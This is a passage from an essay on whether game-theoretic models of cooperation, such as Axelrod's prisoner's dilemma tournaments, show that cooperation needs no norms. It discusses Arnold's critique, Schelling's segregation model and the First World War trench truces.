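If all three are true, the people in the real case don't need norms to cooperate. A researcher can check the first premise by examining the code and the second by running it. The third premise, that the simulation resembles the real case, is about the world, so running more simulations cannot establish it. Without that premise, the result shows only that agents without norms can cooperate under the payoffs, strategies and update rule the researcher assumed.

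Even if all three premises are true and people could cooperate without norms, norms may still be the reason they do. For example, self-interest might be enough to make United States senators return one another's favours, but they might return them because they think it right. To find out, a researcher would need evidence about senators themselves, such as whether those about to retire still return favours.

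### When selfish agents fail to cooperate

Defection among norm-free agents doesn't show that norms are necessary, because something else missing from the simulation might have produced cooperation. For example, an authority could fine every defection in Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma. Defecting gains a player at most 2 points, so a fine above 2 points would make cooperation the better choice, even for selfish strangers who meet once. If the authority caught only half of all defections, the fine would have to be above 4 points. A contract works the same way if a court makes whoever breaks it pay enough.

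In the memoir *A Passion for Cooperation*, Axelrod describes other things that support cooperation and that his original tournaments left out. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund designed a game in which players tell their current partner how others have treated them, which gives everyone a reason to protect their reputation. David Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen showed that groups can sustain cooperation by expelling defectors. Elinor Ostrom found that people who share a resource such as a fishing ground can develop their own ways to limit overuse.

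These arrangements may themselves depend on norms. Courts need judges who refuse bribes, and reputations are useful only if people report honestly. A researcher who adds a court to a simulation should therefore ask whether selfish judges would enforce its rulings. A comparison run in which agents internalise norms can show that norms would be enough to produce cooperation, but not that cooperation requires them.

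### Leaving norms out and assuming people have none

A model can leave a factor out or assume something false about it. A road map that doesn't show hills leaves them out, while a route planner that calculates cycling times as if every road were flat makes a false assumption about them. The omission doesn't matter to a driver who only wants to know which roads connect, and the planner's assumption doesn't matter in a flat region.

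Giving norms zero weight in a model can mean either leaving them out or assuming that people have none, depending on the claim. If a researcher claims only that repeated meetings give people a selfish reason to cooperate, the model just leaves norms out, because people have that reason whatever else they care about. If the researcher uses the model to predict how many people will cooperate, the researcher is assuming that they have no norms, which is false of many people.

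Northcott and Alexandrova write in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* that philosophers of science broadly agree that an idealised model can explain something when its falsehoods make no difference to the result. Whether they make a difference can depend on the situation, as the earlier formula, U = π + wN, shows. Suppose a person faces tit for tat and gains an extra w units of utility each time they cooperate. With a continuation probability of 0.9, steady cooperation is already the best choice when w is zero, so assuming that people have no norms does not change the prediction. With a continuation probability of 0.3, a norm-free agent defects but a person with a w above 1.1 cooperates steadily, so the same assumption gives the wrong prediction for that person.

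Leaving norms out also does harm when the factor under study changes them, as the fine did in the Haifa day-care centres.

### Possible in a model and possible in the world

In *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities* (2013), the philosopher Eckhart Arnold argues that simulations like Axelrod's prove only logical possibilities. They show that a result follows from the model's assumptions without contradiction. The result may still be impossible in reality, because a law of nature rules it out or the conditions it needs exist nowhere. If it does occur, it may have a different cause than in the model.

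Arnold's reruns show why it is hard to apply Axelrod's model to a particular case. In a population of seven strategies, tit for tat led after 50 generations with a 38 percent share. When Arnold raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 3.5, unconditional cooperation led instead, also with 38 percent. In another population, adding an eleventh strategy made constant defection win instead of tit for tat. Anyone applying the model therefore has to measure the payoffs precisely and know which strategies are present.

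Biologists have found it difficult to judge whether an animal's behavior shows cooperation. In 1987 Manfred Milinski used a mirror to give a stickleback an apparent companion as it approached a predator. The fish went closer when the companion seemed to keep up, and Milinski concluded that sticklebacks use something like tit for tat. But a fish may go closer simply because it is safer in a pair. After ten years of debate, Milinski and a colleague decided that they could not tell from the data whether the fish were cooperating at all.

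Arnold still thinks that proving a logical possibility is useful if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It reveals something unexpected, or something that people had thought impossible.
- It completes the best explanation of a known fact, because no good alternative exists.
- It describes a real possibility, with a mechanism that researchers can trace in the world.

Gregor Mendel's work on peas met the second condition. A trait that disappeared in one generation returned in a quarter of the next. Mendel showed that pairs of inherited factors would produce this ratio. Nobody could observe such factors then, but no other mechanism explained the ratio as simply.

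#### Schelling's model of segregation

Arnold's example of a real possibility is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated neighbourhoods. Agents of two colours live on a checkerboard with a few empty squares. An agent moves to the nearest acceptable empty square if too few of its neighbours share its colour. If each agent wants at least 30 percent of its neighbours to share its colour, every agent would accept being in a minority, but the board still ends up divided into areas of one colour. We therefore can't infer that people want segregation just because they live in segregated neighbourhoods.

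Researchers can find out the model's main input by asking people what mix of neighbours they would accept. The result also holds when the threshold and the layout of the board change, so the artificial details probably don't produce it. Arnold therefore considers the mechanism a real possibility. It still may not be the cause of segregation in any particular city, where racism or differences in income and house prices may matter more.

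Arnold thinks Axelrod's model meets none of the three conditions. He argues that the folk theorem had already shown that cooperation can be an equilibrium, that other explanations of real cooperation are usually available, and that nobody can measure the payoffs well enough. The first criticism is too severe, because Axelrod also found that reciprocity could spread through a mixed population, which the theorem doesn't predict. His criticism about measurement is stronger, because small changes in the payoffs or strategies can reverse the result.

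### What a simple model can do

In the memoir, Axelrod presents cooperation among egoists as an optimistic counterpoint to Hobbes. If the claim is that egoists can never cooperate without a government, one model in which they do is enough to disprove it, even if the model doesn't resemble any real society.

This defence works only against claims about egoists in general. Rudolf Schüßler built a simulation in which players can leave a partner at any time. Defectors can exploit someone and move on, but they do badly because cooperators stay together and most players looking for a new partner are defectors. Schüßler believed this result undermined a view he attributed to the sociologists Émile Durkheim and Talcott Parsons, that a society of rational egoists could not sustain cooperation. Arnold replied that such sociologists were probably making a claim about human beings, with their particular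 psychology. They could accept that Schüßler's agents cooperate and still hold that people would not cooperate without norms.

A simple model can also isolate a mechanism. Many things change at once in a real society, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma a researcher can change only the probability of another round and see how the best strategy changes. This suggests what to look for in real societies. If reciprocity sustains cooperation, cooperation should weaken when people can no longer respond to what others do.

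### The truces between the trenches

Axelrod's best-known real example is the "live and let live" system, the truces between the trenches of the First World War. In his memoir, he recalls that he chose it to illustrate the theory and did not expect it to convince anyone, since it was one event picked from a huge number. Many readers nevertheless took it as compelling evidence. In the 1984 book, Axelrod also had the larger aim of explaining how the truces began, lasted and ended, and why they were rare in other wars, so it is fair to use the case to test the strong reading, that cooperation in real societies does not need internalised norms.

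The historical evidence came from the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had studied soldiers' diaries, letters and memoirs. Axelrod treated the opposing units as players who could either shoot to kill or miss on purpose. He reasoned that shooting to kill was the better choice in the short run, whatever the other side did, because weakening the enemy would help a unit survive if its commanders later ordered a major battle. Both units still preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing, so they were in a prisoner's dilemma, and it was a repeated one because they faced each other for long periods.

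Two details fit this account. German snipers fired at cottage walls until they had cut a hole, which showed that they could retaliate. When a battalion left the front line, its men explained the local understandings to their replacements.

The end of the truces is the best evidence for reciprocity, but it doesn't isolate reciprocity as the cause. Headquarters began to order raids on enemy trenches, and could check that they had taken place because a raid produced either prisoners or casualties. Units could no longer answer restraint with restraint, and the truces collapsed. Ashworth wrote that the raids also replaced trust with mistrust and released aggression that soldiers had kept under control.

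#### Where the history differs from the model

Northcott and Alexandrova compared Axelrod's account with Ashworth's history and found that much of the history did not fit.

| If both sides play tit for tat | What happened in the trenches |
|---|---|
| Nobody breaks an established truce | Breaches were common |
| Each breach brings an equal response | The response was often two or three times as strong |
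| Units that keep facing each other cooperate | Most of the front had no truce |
| The type of unit makes no difference | Truces were overwhelmingly between non-elite units |

Northcott and Alexandrova report Ashworth's estimate that truces held about a quarter of the time. Arnold cites the same part of Ashworth's book but puts the figure at one-third. On either figure, Axelrod's account leaves most of the front unexplained.

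Some of these gaps are omissions and others are errors. The prisoner's dilemma alone doesn't predict how strongly soldiers will retaliate, while tit for tat predicts it incorrectly. Axelrod could explain the elite units by changing their payoffs, for example by assuming that they value courage more than survival. Arnold objected that this adds nothing, since anyone could guess without a model that elite soldiers would follow orders.

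Northcott and Alexandrova conclude that the prisoner's dilemma doesn't explain the truces and wasn't useful as a guide to them. Soldiers already understood reciprocity, and Ashworth had described it. This is a good argument that the model taught historians little, but it doesn't show that reciprocity was unimportant. The soldiers' explanations are evidence that they relied on it.

#### How the truces began

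Binmore objected that tit for tat begins by cooperating, whereas the soldiers began by fighting. A model whose players start by cooperating assumes what it is supposed to explain. Axelrod's book describes how some truces started. Both sides collected their rations at the same hours, and heavy rain sometimes made fighting almost impossible. Each side could then see that the other was holding back, and the restraint sometimes continued when the weather improved. But this explanation comes from the history, since the model doesn't include ration times or weather.

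Axelrod's result that a small cluster of reciprocators can succeed among defectors only partly answers Binmore. A battalion could not choose its opponents, so both sides on the same stretch of front had to try restraint at about the same time.

#### Whether the soldiers faced a dilemma

The most basic objection is that the soldiers may not have been in a prisoner's dilemma. The political scientist Joanne Gowa raised this doubt in a review, *Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (1986), which quotes Ashworth's remark that "aggression and survival were inversely related". The statistician Andrew Gelman later made the same point independently in *Methodology as ideology* (2008), arguing that soldiers who held their fire were simply reducing their immediate risk. A soldier who fired revealed his position, and the enemy might shoot back at it.

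If holding fire was safer whatever the enemy did, the soldiers were playing something like the harmony game from the last section, in which even a selfish player has no reason to defect. Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner’s Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005) argued that the fighting, rather than the restraint, would then need an explanation. Gelman added on Good Authority, a political science website, that commanders had to manipulate the situation to make soldiers shoot.

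Gelman and Axelrod disagree partly because they consider different players. Killing an enemy might slightly improve the later chances of a battalion of about a thousand men, but the soldier who fired took much of the immediate risk alone. Firing was therefore closer to contributing to a public good, and a soldier who held his fire was free riding on his own army. An army might need orders, punishment or a norm of courage to make soldiers fight.

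Gelman's account explains why soldiers held their fire, but not why they answered one grenade with three. It also fits the artillery less well, because gunners were much harder for the enemy to hit. Infantrymen sometimes persuaded their gunners to answer enemy shelling by shelling the opposing infantry, who would then press their own gunners to stop. This was reciprocity, even if many soldiers did not want to shoot. The payoffs probably differed between infantry and artillery and between weapons, so a single payoff table cannot represent them all.

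#### What the truces show about norms

If Gelman is right, selfish soldiers could have kept the peace without norms, but the prisoner's dilemma would not be the reason. The strong reading would then be correct about many of these soldiers even though Axelrod's argument for it fails.

However, the soldiers did have norms, so the truces are not a case of cooperation without them. Axelrod's book tells of a German soldier who climbed onto the edge of his trench to apologise for shelling by Prussian artillery and say he hoped nobody was hurt. Axelrod saw moral regret in this, beyond any wish to avoid retaliation, and suggested that cooperation had changed what the soldiers valued. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare* also describes soldiers imposing sanctions on their own side as well as on the enemy. Self-interest may have started the truces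 and norms may have helped them last, but the evidence cannot show whether they would have lasted as long without norms.

Norms could also prevent a truce. If elite soldiers kept fighting because they valued courage above survival, a norm stopped the cooperation that self-interest would have supported. After raids, soldiers felt a duty to avenge their dead comrades, which led to further attacks. Comparing selfish agents with agents that have norms would lead to the wrong conclusion about the trenches if the only norms included were ones that favour cooperation with the enemy.

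### Designing institutions for selfish people

One can also defend the assumption of self-interest without believing that people are selfish. The philosopher David Hume held that anyone who designs a system of government should suppose every man to be a knave, although he accepted that this isn't true of people. Binmore cites Hume in warning that constitutions need protection against people who only pretend to accept the rules.

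Hume's advice makes sense because a few selfish people can do a lot of damage. Suppose a farm stall has an unattended cash box and 95 of every 100 customers pay. The five who don't pay cost the farmer little, but a single thief could take all the money, so the farmer should lock the box. Even if only 5 percent of people are selfish, about 40 percent of randomly formed groups of ten will contain at least one, so any arrangement that one selfish person can ruin will often fail.

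This reasoning supports using norm-free agents as a stress test. Engineers may load a bridge with more weight than they expect it to carry, and the farmer can likewise plan for thieves without believing that most customers steal. But if the farmer took the assumption that everyone is selfish as a description of customers, he or she would expect nobody to pay at an unattended stall and might wrongly close a profitable one.

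An institution that keeps selfish agents cooperating has passed a demanding test, provided that everyone in the simulation is selfish, including the officials who enforce the rules. If an inspector is programmed to be honest, that honesty is a hidden norm. The result also applies only to the opportunities for cheating that the designer included. If the institution fails, people with norms might still make it work, as the paying customers do at the stall. The designer then knows that the institution depends on something besides self-interest, and can decide whether to rely on that or add a safeguard.

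However, self-interest isn't always the hardest case. Some people in the public goods experiments gave up money to punish high contributors, and the elite units in the trenches were harder to keep at peace than soldiers who mainly wanted to survive. A stress test should therefore include selfish agents, spiteful agents, and agents whose norms oppose cooperation. It should also include agents whose norms can weaken, as the Haifa parents' norms seem to have done.
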